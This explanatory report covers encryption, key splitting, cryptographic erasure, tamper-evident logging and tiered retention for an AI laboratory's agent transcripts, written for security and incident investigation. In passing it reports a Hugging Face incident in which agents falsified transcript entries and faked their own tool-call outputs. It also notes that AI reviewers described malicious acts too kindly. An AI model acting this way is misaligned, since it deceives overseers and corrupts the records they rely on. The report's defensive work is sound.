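A laboratory that searches its caches, snapshots and old images for leftover transcripts will probably still miss some. If its software encrypts records before storing them, a copy that nobody found is useless to a thief without the key. Encryption also makes deletion easier, because destroying one key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. Proving that a record is unaltered takes a separate technique.

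### A fresh key for each run

Encryption at rest means encrypting stored data, as opposed to data in transit or in use. A laboratory could encrypt its whole archive with one key, but then anyone who needed a single transcript would need the key to all of them. Envelope encryption avoids this with two layers of keys. Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS* and Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describe the procedure, which would work like this for an agent's run:

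1. The recording software generates a random key for the run and encrypts the records with it.
2. It sends this run key to a separate key service, which encrypts it with a master key and returns the result.
3. The software stores the encrypted run key beside the encrypted records and erases the readable run key from memory.
4. To open the records later, a person or program fetches both and asks the key service to decrypt the run key.
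5. The service checks whether the reader has permission, logs the request and returns the run key, which unlocks that run and no other.

The master key never leaves the key service, and the service never handles the records. Suppose each of the hypothetical laboratory's 1,000 agents completes one run a day. A year of run keys, at 32 bytes each, is about 12 MB. To replace its master key, the laboratory has to re-encrypt those 12 MB instead of 7.3 TB of text.

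The log of decryption requests is itself useful. The sample entry in AWS's *Decrypt* records who made the request, when, and from which network address, but not the data. AWS also logs some requests it refuses, and these entries could reveal an intruder testing what a stolen account can open.

Requiring a separate request for each run's key also makes bulk theft slower and easier to notice. A thief would need 365,000 keys to read the laboratory's full year of records. If the service gave each researcher at most 200 keys a day, a thief using one researcher's account would need five years. An AI auditor that reads every new run needs 1,000 keys a day, so its credentials would be more dangerous if stolen. The service could limit the damage by giving the auditor keys only to runs from the past week.

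These limits work only if the software asks for a key each time, and some software reuses keys instead. According to a 2019 forum thread in which tsillan took part, Amazon's message-queue service reuses a key for five minutes by default and can be set to reuse it for up to 24 hours. Reads during that time don't appear in the key service's log. A laboratory that wants a complete record of who opened what should turn off key reuse for its archive or log each read separately.

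The arrangement also works only if different people control the data and the keys. Google Cloud's *Encrypting application data* describes a setup that keeps the two in separate projects and has different accounts manage the keys and use them. A storage administrator can then move or delete files but can't read them.

### What encryption stops

| What the attacker has | Can the attacker read the records? |
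|---|---|
| A stolen disk | No |
| A copied backup | No, unless it also contains the master key or a reader's credentials |
| Control of the storage account, without access to keys | No, but the attacker can delete or damage the files |
| The credentials of an authorized reader | Yes, within that reader's permissions, until the owner cancels them |
| Control of a computer where someone has records open | Yes, because the text and the run key are in its memory |
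| A copy that someone made after decrypting the records | Yes |

Encryption helps little when one machine holds everything needed to decrypt the data. MariaDB's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) Key Management Service (KMS) Encryption Plugin Advanced Usage* warns that an intruder on a database server that stores credentials for the key service can read the encrypted keys, have the service decrypt them and then decrypt the data. An intruder with full control of the machine could, in theory, read the decrypted keys from memory.

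The internal assistant that summarizes a restricted transcript for the wrong employee is also an authorized reader, so encryption wouldn't stop that leak.

Full-disk encryption, a simpler and more common method, protects against even less. It encrypts everything on a disk with a key that the computer unlocks when it starts. After that, any program with permission to open a file can read it as plain text. Full-disk encryption would not have protected DeepSeek's exposed database, because the running database would have returned decrypted data to every visitor.

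### Splitting the master key among five people

Anyone who holds the master key can read the whole archive, so a thief could gain access by bribing or deceiving one administrator. A laboratory can reduce this risk by splitting the key among five people so that at least three of them must cooperate to use it.

The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a curve. Suppose the secret is 7. The software picks two other numbers at random, say 2 and 1, and forms the curve:

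y = 7 + 2x + x²

It gives each of the five holders one point on the curve. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, y is 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three holders can work out the curve and find the secret, 7, at x = 0. Two holders can't, because for every possible secret there is a curve that fits both their points. Real systems use far larger numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

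Boneh and Lipton (1996), in *A Revocable Backup System*, suggested splitting keys this way among several outside servers. If any three of five shares are enough to rebuild the key, two dishonest holders cannot recover it, and it remains usable if two holders lose their shares.

Requiring more key holders to decrypt the records makes theft harder but slows access in an emergency. The table is based on the illustrative assumptions that holders act independently and that each has a 5% chance of giving in to a thief and a 50% chance of answering an urgent call within an hour.

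| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance of opening the archive within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five people with full copies | 23% | 97% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 81% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 50% |
| Any four of five | 0.003% | 19% |

The actual risk of theft is probably higher than these figures, because the same attack may compromise several holders who work together and use the same kind of laptop.

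The delay matters because incidents can happen outside office hours. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the unusual account activity on a Sunday, July 19, 2026. If each holder had an 80% chance of answering, three of five could open the archive within an hour 94% of the time, so a laboratory that splits its keys should put the holders on call and spread them across time zones. It could also leave the newest transcripts under ordinary access controls so that an investigation can start without the holders.

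A laboratory can also lock itself out of its own archive. Blaze pointed out in *Key Management in an Encrypting File System* that strong encryption can make an organization's security conflict with its need to manage its own information, since only people with the key can read the files. If three of the five holders lose their shares, nobody can decrypt the archive. *File System Design with Assured Delete* describes a design Perlman developed at Sun Microsystems, in which each administrator has a smart card with its own secret. The system encrypts each share with one card's secret, so it can back up the shares without exposing them.

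Once three people combine their shares on one computer, an intruder on that computer can take the whole key. Threshold cryptography avoids this by having each holder's device do part of the calculation, so the full key never exists in one place. The holders should also decrypt only the run keys that an investigation needs. METR's investigation, for example, would have needed about 1,300 run keys, not the master key.

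### Deleting a record by destroying its key

Cryptographic erasure makes data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. Boneh and Lipton proposed it in 1996 as a way to delete files from backup tapes. Many institutions copied their entire file system every month and stored the tapes indefinitely, so a deleted file survived on dozens of them. An operator would have had to load each tape to remove the file, and might have missed one.

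In their system, the computer encrypts each file with a random key before writing it to tape. To delete the file from every tape, the user has the computer erase the key. The user can also schedule keys to expire. If a document gets a new key each month and the computer keeps only the last 12 expired keys, backup copies more than about a year old become unreadable without anyone touching a tape.

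The keys need a backup too, or a disk crash would destroy everything. May (1996) objected in a mailing list post, *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers*, that keys are also data, so the scheme only moves the problem from one set of data to another. He expected many internet providers to back up the disk with the keys.

Boneh and Lipton's design reduces this problem but does not remove it. The computer keeps all the keys in one file and encrypts that file with a new master key at every backup. The operator writes down the new master key and destroys the old one, which makes every earlier backup of the key file unreadable. With daily backups, a deletion becomes final within 24 hours. The operator still has to destroy the old master key, but destroying one short number is easier than destroying a large collection of backup tapes.

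Ordinary envelope encryption has the weakness that May described. The encrypted run key is stored beside the records, so every backup of the records includes it. Even if a laboratory deletes the run key from its main store, anyone with a backup and access to the master key can still recover the transcript. Destroying the master key would make the transcript unreadable, but also the rest of the archive.

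Perlman proposes giving each file an expiry date when the system creates it, and using a separate key for each date. Outside services hold the keys and destroy each one on its expiry date. The services don't back up their keys, so the owner uses several services with independent keys and can still read its files if one service loses a key early. Each service needs about 10,000 keys to cover thirty years of daily expiry dates, and all customers can share the same set. The owner disguises each decryption request mathematically so that the service can't see what it is decrypting.

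Perlman also found a flaw that arises in the 1996 scheme when an outside server holds the master keys. The server deletes old keys on a fixed schedule, so if a disaster keeps a site offline too long, the site loses all its data.

The hypothetical laboratory could combine dated keys with envelope encryption. The key service would encrypt each run key with the key for that run's deletion date, rather than with a single master key. Keeping transcripts for up to two years would require about 730 dated keys. When the service destroyed a day's key, every backup of the transcripts due for deletion that day would become unreadable, so the 60 days of nightly backups would no longer extend a 90-day limit to 150 days.

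A run that is flagged or under legal hold needs a later deletion date. The service can decrypt the run key and encrypt it again with the key for the new date, which means processing 32 bytes instead of 20 MB of text. It has to do this before the original date, because nobody can reverse the deletion, even if notice of a hold arrives only a day late.

Unlike ordinary deletion, destroying a key also affects copies that a thief already has. If someone stole an encrypted backup in March but never got the keys, destroying the keys in June makes the stolen copy permanently unreadable.

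### When cryptographic erasure fails

NIST, the US standards agency, endorses cryptographic erasure under certain conditions. Its current guidance, Revision 2 of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced a 2014 version. NIST says the revision lets organizations use more types of key for cryptographic erasure and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. The second change matters for envelope encryption because the master key is kept in a separate service.

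The public draft of July 2025 explains why erasing data by destroying its encryption key is attractive. It typically takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the disk. Overwriting, by contrast, can miss spare areas of flash memory. Cloud customers can't reach the physical disks, so destroying the key may be their only option.

The draft also explains when the method fails. The owner has to destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups or with a third party, and the draft advises against relying on erasure unless the owner is confident about where those copies went. Encryption software often stores keys on the same disk as the data, where a copy may survive. The method is also unsuitable if sensitive data was on the disk before anyone turned encryption on, so a laboratory that starts encrypting its archive today still has to find and overwrite the plain text it stored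 earlier.

Destroying a key doesn't erase text that someone has already decrypted. Perlman says that her design can't stop users from saving a readable copy. Readable copies of research records might remain in an auditor's working folder, a search index or a document into which a researcher pasted a passage. A thief who obtained a run key before it was destroyed can also keep it.

The encrypted text remains, so the erasure lasts only until someone breaks the encryption. Boneh and Lipton recommended unusually long keys for this reason, since tapes stay in storage for decades. The weaknesses that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found in widely used cryptography in 2026 show that this risk is real. But research secrets lose value quickly. If a transcript loses half its value each year, someone who breaks the encryption after ten years gets about 0.1% of the original value.

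### Checking a log after deleting part of it

Investigators want a log that nobody can change, but a retention limit requires the laboratory to delete records from it. A hash chain can meet both requirements if the laboratory stores a hash of each record in the log and keeps the record itself elsewhere.

A hash function, written H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash or work back from a hash to an unknown input. For each entry i, the software picks a random number called a salt and calculates:

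commitment(i) = H(salt(i), content(i))

hash(i) = H(hash(i − 1), commitment(i))

The log stores the commitment and the hash. The content and the salt go into the encrypted archive. Because each hash depends on the one before it, a change to any commitment alters every later hash.

A toy version shows how this works. Let H(a, b) be the remainder when 3a + 5b is divided by 97, and let the chain start from 0. This rule is far too simple to be secure, but it makes the arithmetic easy to check.

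| Entry | Content | Salt | Commitment | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 58 | 40 | 6 |
| 2 | 45 | 21 | 94 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 76 | 87 | 56 |

For the second entry, 3 × 21 + 5 × 45 = 288, which leaves a commitment of 94. Then 3 × 6 + 5 × 94 = 488, which leaves a hash of 3.

Now the laboratory deletes the second entry's content, 45, and its salt, 21, but keeps its commitment, 94. An auditor can recalculate the hashes from the three commitments and get 6, 3 and 56 as before. The auditor can also check the contents of the first and third entries against their commitments. The chain still shows that the deleted entry existed and where it came in the sequence.

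Suppose an intruder had instead changed the second entry's content to 46 and updated its commitment to match. The commitment would be 2, and the final hash would be 34 rather than 56. Removing the second entry would make the final hash 65.

The intruder could then recalculate all the later hashes and store 34 as the final one. To notice the change, the auditor would need a copy of the original final hash, 56, stored where the intruder couldn't reach it. A laboratory could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour without revealing anything about the research.

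### Why the commitment needs a salt

Without a salt, a thief with the log could recover a short deleted entry by guessing. Suppose the entry contained only the learning rate that worked best, and there are 1,000 plausible values. The thief could hash all 1,000 in well under a second and see which one matched. A random 128-bit salt prevents this, because the thief would have to try about 3 × 10^38 salts for each guess.

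The laboratory has to delete the salt along with the content. The simplest way is to encrypt them together, so that destroying one key erases both. Each entry also needs its own salt, because two entries with the same content and salt would have the same commitment, and a reader could tell that an agent had repeated itself.

### What tamper-evident logging costs

In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, which means that an intruder who takes over a logging system can't forge entries from before the break-in. A system can achieve this by marking each entry using a secret key, then replacing the key with its hash and erasing the old one. The intruder finds only the current key and can't compute earlier keys from it.

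In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to check one entry without reading the whole log. Their system hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the owner supplies one neighboring hash from each level. If the hypothetical laboratory's agents wrote steps as long as those in Wang and colleagues' coding runs, they would log about 1.3 billion steps a year. A proof for any one step would need 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

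*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system for agents that combines a hash chain and a tree. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Logging the laboratory's 3.6 million daily steps this way would take about three minutes of computing and add 1.8 GB to its 20 GB of daily text. These measurements come mainly from artificial workloads on one computer, but a real system could be several times slower without anyone noticing.

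The researchers also tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last event because no later entry depended on it. The chain combined with the tree, which commits to events in batches of 100, caught every edit and deletion.

Neither method could detect a fork, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people, because each version is consistent on its own. To catch forks, Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one hash per batch on a public blockchain. The estimated cost per 100,000 events is $2.30 on a low-cost network or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They say that storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a blockchain makes sense when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust. A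 laboratory that already has an outside auditor could send the hashes to that auditor for almost nothing.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call for Aegis, a system that writes signed, hash-chained records. Most of that delay probably comes from a network round trip and a check of each call against safety rules, which the figure includes. Even the full delay would add only about 30 seconds a day to each of the laboratory's agents. Delay is therefore a poor reason to do without tamper-evident logs, yet only two of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records in this way.

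Agent Flight Recorder isn't quite suited to deletable research records. Its published design stores a hash of each event's content and describes no salt, so someone could still guess short entries after they are deleted. It also derives the encryption keys for a whole batch from one batch key. Deleting a single event's key is ineffective because anyone with the batch key can calculate that key again. To delete one event, the laboratory would have to destroy the batch key, which would also make the other events unreadable unless it had first re-encrypted them under a new key.

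The system also leaves out chains of thought, partly because they raise intellectual property concerns. A laboratory that wants them as evidence could log a salted commitment to each one and keep the text in its encrypted archive. The log would not reveal the reasoning, but investigators could later confirm that the archived text had not been altered.

### What a chain can't prove

A hash chain can prove that a record hasn't changed since the software logged it, but not that the record was true. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified transcript entries. If an agent does this before the recorder receives the entries, the false entries will still pass verification.

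The chain also can't prove that the log is complete. If an agent acts through a route the recorder doesn't cover, the log has no entry to check. Investigators can look for such gaps by comparing the log with records the agent couldn't influence, such as network traffic and the key service's list of requests. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running, which would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built this.

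An intruder who takes over the recorder can write anything to the log from then on. It can also rewrite earlier records whose hashes have not yet been sent elsewhere, so sending hashes more often reduces how much history it can alter. If the recorder logs one event a second and sends hashes out after every 100 events, the intruder could rewrite at most about 100 seconds of history from before the break-in.

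The chain still verifies after a deletion, so it can't show whether the laboratory deleted a record on schedule or to hide something. The software should therefore add an entry for each deletion, with the run identifier, the rule that applied and the person who approved any exception. If 40 transcripts from the week of an incident were deleted a month early, an investigator could then see who approved it.

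### Protection at each security level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assign most of these measures to particular security levels.

| Level | Measures for stored records |
|---|---|
| ISL2, against individual professional hackers | Disk or file-system encryption on every device that holds secret methods, including exported copies and logs |
| ISL3, against major criminal groups and insiders | Central control of device encryption, with the power to destroy keys remotely; split keys for the most sensitive secrets; cryptographic erasure or another secure method for retired storage |
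| ISL4, against leading state-backed groups | Separate keys for each compartment and its backups; two-person access to the most sensitive methods; write-once media for security logs and access records; encryption designed to resist quantum computers where appropriate |

If a laboratory divides its archive into ten equal compartments, each with its own key and list of permitted readers, a thief who gets one key can read only a tenth of the text. This protection is lost if one search tool or AI auditor holds all ten keys.

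RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, so a laboratory could reasonably adopt some measures early. Separate keys for each project are easy to add once a key service is running, and they limit the damage from a stolen password, which even a weak attacker might obtain. Split keys slow down urgent work, so they make more sense for old archives and recovery keys than for records that are read every day.

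Write-once media physically prevent anyone from overwriting or erasing an entry, whereas a hash chain only reveals the change afterwards. Such media are therefore good for storing access records and the hashes of a chain, but bad for readable transcripts, because the laboratory could delete a transcript only by destroying the whole disk or tape. If it has to store transcripts there, it should encrypt them first and keep the keys on something it can erase.

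## Sorting kept records into storage tiers

Encryption keeps out people who have no key, but a thief who steals an authorized reader's credentials can open whatever that reader can. A tiered archive limits the damage by storing records at several levels, each with its own retrieval speed, access rules and retention limit, so that most readers can open only a small part of the archive.

A White House memo, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), sets two tiers for security logs. It requires federal agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. Searchable logs are ready for immediate analysis, while retrievable logs must first go through another step, such as being copied out of slow storage. These tiers differ in speed, but in a research archive the slower tiers should also have fewer readers.

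Saving money is a poor reason to set up tiers for text. At the Amazon prices listed by the software vendor groundcover, the hypothetical laboratory's 7.3 TB would cost about $168 a month in standard storage and $7 in the cheapest archive class. Amazon charges for at least 180 days of storage in that class, even if the customer deletes a file sooner. Archived files are slow to retrieve but still online, so anyone with the right account, including a thief, can request one and wait for it. Moving old transcripts there without changing who can read them would add little security.

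### Four levels for the hypothetical laboratory

| | Recent store | Restricted store | Offline store | Proof log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Transcripts, notes and experiment logs up to 30 days old | The same records from day 31 to day 90, and flagged runs under review | Reviewed incidents, random samples and the records behind published results | Hashes, run numbers and dates, with no research text |
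| Readers | Members of the project | One person per approved request | Investigators, with three of five key holders | Auditors |
| Retrieval time | Seconds | Up to four hours | One or two days | Seconds |
| Retention limit | 30 days after the run ends | 90 days after the run ends, or the end of the review | Usually one year | None |
| What happens next | Software moves the record to the restricted store | Software copies selected records to the offline store and deletes the rest | The laboratory destroys the record's key | The entry stays |

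The recent store has to be fast because staff use it to debug runs and respond to alerts. OpenAI now expects teams that receive an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Teams could hardly check an alert in that time if each transcript took four hours to retrieve.

To open a transcript in the restricted store, a researcher names the run and gives a reason. If a second person approves, the key service opens that run for one day. The top level of the federal scheme also requires just-in-time access, meaning staff get access only when they need it. The restricted store has no full-text search, so researchers find runs through the event log, which lists times, tools and run identifiers.

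The federal scheme's top level requires two approvals before anyone retires a log. With 1,000 runs expiring every day, the laboratory could have two people approve each day's list instead of each run.

The offline store consists of encrypted disks that staff connect once a month to add new records. Selected records stay in the restricted store until then. Investigators read the disks on an isolated computer.

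For each run, the proof log has a salted hash, a random run number, and the dates when the run ended and when the laboratory deleted the run's records. It grows by less than 30 MB a year. An auditor can use it to confirm that an offline record is unaltered or that a deleted run existed. It should leave out project names, since even the number of runs per project would reveal the laboratory's priorities.

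Some records don't fit this sequence because agents need them every day. Current code stays in its own repository. Each project's list of failed experiments, with settings and results, stays in the recent store until the project ends, so that agents don't repeat those experiments. The list then moves to the restricted store, where it stays for a year and other teams can request it.

### Choosing which runs to keep longer

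Once staff finish reviewing a flagged run, it goes to the offline store along with any runs it exchanged messages with. Few people need these records from day to day, but the records could matter in a lawsuit or help explain a later incident.

Published results also qualify, because publication makes a method less valuable to a thief and makes someone more likely to question the result. The laboratory should keep the code, settings and data versions, as well as the results of rejected experiments, so that an auditor can check how the agent chose which experiment to report. The full transcripts may contain unpublished ideas, so publication alone doesn't justify keeping them.

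A laboratory that kept only these two groups would have little evidence of problems that nobody yet knew to look for, because a monitor flags the behavior it was designed to detect. AWS similarly warns that recording only an agent's errors makes it harder to reconstruct the full sequence of events.

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first selected transcripts using known signs of the attack, but this selection contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR's early search for deception in that selection missed that agents were faking the output of their own tool calls. After receiving the wider set, the investigators added a search for tampering and found at least 96 successful cases.

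A random sample guards against this. If the laboratory keeps 1% of runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n runs with some behavior is:

chance = 1 − 0.99^n

The sample has a 10% chance of including at least one example of a behavior that occurs in ten runs, a 63% chance if it occurs in 100 runs, and a 95% chance if it occurs in 300. It would therefore probably include examples of a habit that is spreading among agents, but it would have only a 1% chance of including a particular run, such as the spreadsheet task of May 8.

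Reviewers can also use the sample to test the monitor. The sample would contain about 3,650 of the year's 365,000 runs. If reviewers found five serious problems that the monitor had missed, the monitor probably missed about 500 across all runs, with a plausible range of about 160 to 1,170.

The software should choose the sample with random numbers that agents can't see or influence. If agents work in teams, it should choose whole teams, because one agent's messages may make little sense without the replies. A team of 50 agents counts as one choice, so it gives a less precise estimate of how common a behavior is than 50 runs chosen separately would.

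### One project per account

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartments with a fictional company that has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the method's efficiency depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Anyone who breaks into any of their accounts can steal it.

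At ISL1 the company has secure logins and encrypted messages, but any employee can open any team's repository. At ISL2 a team leader sends Chen a summary that answers the question without revealing the recipe. At ISL3 software enforces the boundary, logs the transfer and raises an alert because these two teams have never exchanged material. At ISL4 two people approve the transfer, and the copy carries a marker that identifies Chen as its recipient. At ISL5 the teams work in separate buildings, and Chen doesn't know who is on the other team.

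These scenarios explain the design but don't measure how well it works. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of the benefit. If the hypothetical laboratory divides its agents equally among ten projects, each project produces 2 GB of text a day. A researcher with access to one project's recent store can open 60 GB, less than 1% of a year's archive.

Project boundaries are useful only if the tools enforce them. Each project needs its own search index, because a shared index would contain text from all ten projects. An AI assistant should search with the permissions of the person asking. For systems at ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to one place.

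The boundaries between projects can also hinder an investigation. The spreadsheet task and the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack would probably have belonged to different projects, so an investigator with access to only one would have missed the connection. The laboratory therefore needs an emergency role that, with approval from two people, gives access to every project for a limited time. The federal memo similarly lets agencies store logs in many places as long as their central security team can readily use them.

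CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that a single central store can become a "fragile chokepoint" or remove context from the records, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. CISA considers a central store weaker than separate stores under strong common rules.

### Download caps need search limits

Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy the laboratory's full year of text in about 16 hours. If the laboratory limited each account to 10 GB a day, the same theft would take two years.

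The cap protects much less against a thief who can search the records. The best ideas from a year of research might fit in 5 MB, or 1.25 million tokens. A thief who found the right passages could take them in one day, using 0.05% of the allowance.

Lowering the cap far enough to prevent this would interfere with ordinary work. If the cap were set at what a person can read in eight hours, about 160,000 tokens or 0.64 MB, a researcher's AI debugging tool couldn't open even one agent's 20 MB transcript. The laboratory could instead run such tools inside the archive's own environment and count toward the cap only the answers that leave it. But a thief could still ask the tool for the most effective training methods, and a good answer could contain the secret.

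Search results can leak a lot without any downloads. If an account can make 200 searches a day and each displays ten excerpts of 500 characters, the thief can read 1 MB of selected text a day. A useful set of limits would be:

- search covers only the researcher's own project and the past 30 days;
- results show run identifiers and one line of text, and this text counts toward the download cap;
- broad questions, such as a request for a project's best results, need a stated reason;
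- the system logs every search and alerts security staff to unusual patterns.

These limits make theft slower and easier to notice, but a patient thief can phrase searches the way a researcher would. OpenAI is adding alerts based on data volume to its research network, but these would also be unlikely to catch someone taking a few megabytes.

Decoys could help secure an agent archive. For example, a fake transcript with an attractive title could trigger an alert when someone opens it. OpenAI plans to add tripwires based on deception, and at ISL4 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include slightly altered training recipes that can be traced to the leaker if they turn up elsewhere. The laboratory would have to keep its own agents away from the decoys, or the agents might waste computing on false settings.

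### Replacing transcripts with summaries

A laboratory could delete transcripts early and keep a summary of each run. If each summary were 1,000 tokens long, a year of them would take up about 1.5 GB, one five-thousandth the size of the original text. People and agents could also read the summaries far more easily than the transcripts.

A thief could also use the summaries. All 365,000 would fit within one day's allowance under the 10 GB cap, and copying them would take about 12 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. Having a cheap AI model read them would cost about $37, which a lone amateur (OC1) could afford. Reading the full transcripts would cost $180,000, but the thief could skip that step because the laboratory would already have paid to summarize them.

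Summaries also lose evidence, because whoever writes one has to decide what will matter. METR eventually ran twelve searches for different kinds of behavior across its transcripts. It had developed eight by the end of its second visit and added the other four during its third, when it had more data. Summaries written for the first eight searches might have left out evidence relevant to the other four. CISA similarly warns that security logs a system has reduced to summaries can prove inadequate once an analyst starts to investigate.

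The AI model that writes a summary can also make mistakes. METR found that its AI readers missed data and described malicious acts too kindly. Nobody can correct such mistakes after the laboratory deletes the transcript. CISA's guidance treats AI output as derived data and advises agencies to preserve its link to the original record so that someone can challenge the output.

The laboratory could check a random set of summaries against the transcripts before deleting anything. If reviewers compared 300 and found no serious errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 3,650 misleading summaries a year.

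For failed experiments, a table of settings and results is a better replacement. Software can copy these from the experiment logs without a model interpreting them, though the table won't explain why the agent chose those settings. Model-written summaries work well as a guide to transcripts that still exist, or for sharing an answer across projects without the method, as in Chen's case. The laboratory should protect these summaries at least as strictly as the transcripts they describe.

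### Three policies, two events

Suppose the laboratory has been running for a year and must choose whether to keep all its logs searchable, delete them after 30 days, or sort them into the four tiers described above. Under the first two policies, every researcher can search all ten projects and download without a cap. Under the tiered policy, each researcher can search one project and download up to 1 GB a day, enough for 50 full transcripts.

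In one event, the laboratory discovers an incident 73 days after its first trace appeared in a transcript that no monitor flagged. In the other, an outsider gets one researcher's credentials and uses them for a week before anyone notices.

| | Keep everything searchable | Delete after 30 days | Tiered storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the 73 days before discovery | All 1,460 GB | 600 GB | All 1,460 GB |
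| Transcript with the first trace | Available in seconds | Deleted 43 days before discovery | Available within four hours |
| Text the outsider can reach in a week | 7,440 GB from ten projects | 740 GB from ten projects | 74 GB from one project |
| Text the outsider can download | All of it | All of it | 7 GB |

Keeping everything gives investigators the most evidence, but it also exposes the most research to the outsider. At 1 gigabit a second, the outsider could copy the whole archive on the first day and collect new transcripts for the rest of the week.

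Deleting logs after 30 days reduces the amount stolen by 90%, but the outsider still gets the newest work from every project. Investigators also lose the logs from the beginning of the incident, so they may be able to describe the damage without learning how the behavior started.

Tiered storage preserves the first trace for only another 17 days unless someone stops the deletion. If the trace had been 91 days old, like the file that OpenAI's agents wrote on April 20, the laboratory would have deleted the transcript one day before it discovered the incident, unless the transcript was in the random sample, which had a 1% chance of including it. The event log would still show which run wrote the file and when, but not why.

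Even with tiered storage, the outsider could use search to find the project's best recent ideas, and a gigabyte a day is ample for copying them, so the laboratory should assume that it has lost them. The other nine projects would be safe unless the researcher's account also had access to them.

Most of this protection comes from dividing the archive by project. If the laboratory kept everything but limited each researcher to one project, the outsider could reach 744 GB. That is almost the same as the 740 GB within reach if the laboratory deleted logs after 30 days without dividing them, and investigators would keep all their evidence. For a laboratory worried mainly about stolen passwords, separating projects is a better first step than a short retention limit.

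Separation doesn't help against an intruder who takes over the storage system and its keys. That intruder would get 7.3 TB if the laboratory kept everything, about 1.8 TB under tiered storage and 0.6 TB under 30-day deletion. Tiered storage would expose as much data as deleting logs after 90 days, plus a small amount for flagged runs under review. The intruder couldn't reach the offline store unless staff had connected its disks.

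### The delay and staff time that tiers require

Searching all the transcripts for a trace that nobody has identified is much harder than opening one known transcript within four hours. For the incident above, investigators would have to copy 43 days of text (860 GB) from the restricted store to an isolated workspace and index it. Copying would take about two hours at 1 gigabit a second. Having a cheap AI model read all the text once would cost about $21,500. The laboratory could probably start a full search within a day or two if its staff had practiced.

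Assembling records can take much longer without preparation. METR asked OpenAI for a broader set of data on August 3, and OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial additional time. The investigators continued with the records they had and received a nearly complete set of transcripts on August 15.

Tiers also create routine work. If researchers made 20 requests a day for restricted transcripts and each took ten minutes to approve, the laboratory would spend more than three hours a day approving them. Someone would have to be available at night. Staff would also have to maintain ten sets of permissions, move disks and keep enough key holders on call. If approval is too slow, researchers may save private copies of transcripts before day 31, which would undo much of the protection.

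A 2021 rule required federal agencies to keep 12 months of logs in active storage and 18 months in cold storage, according to the South Dakota Department of Labor and Regulation's *Logging Fact Sheet*. Vought withdrew the rule in May 2026, writing that some of its requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use, had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The replacement gives agencies 320 days after CISA releases its guidance to reach the second-highest level of the new scheme. A laboratory with one archive has a much simpler task than an agency with hundreds of systems, but the work will probably still take months.

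With the invented inputs used earlier and a one-year half-life, a 90-day limit cuts the expected loss from theft by about $6 million a year compared with keeping everything. That is far more than a few administrators would cost, but a smaller laboratory with less to lose might not need the full design. It could divide its archive by project, delete ordinary transcripts after 90 days, and keep flagged runs and a random sample in an encrypted folder that two people control.
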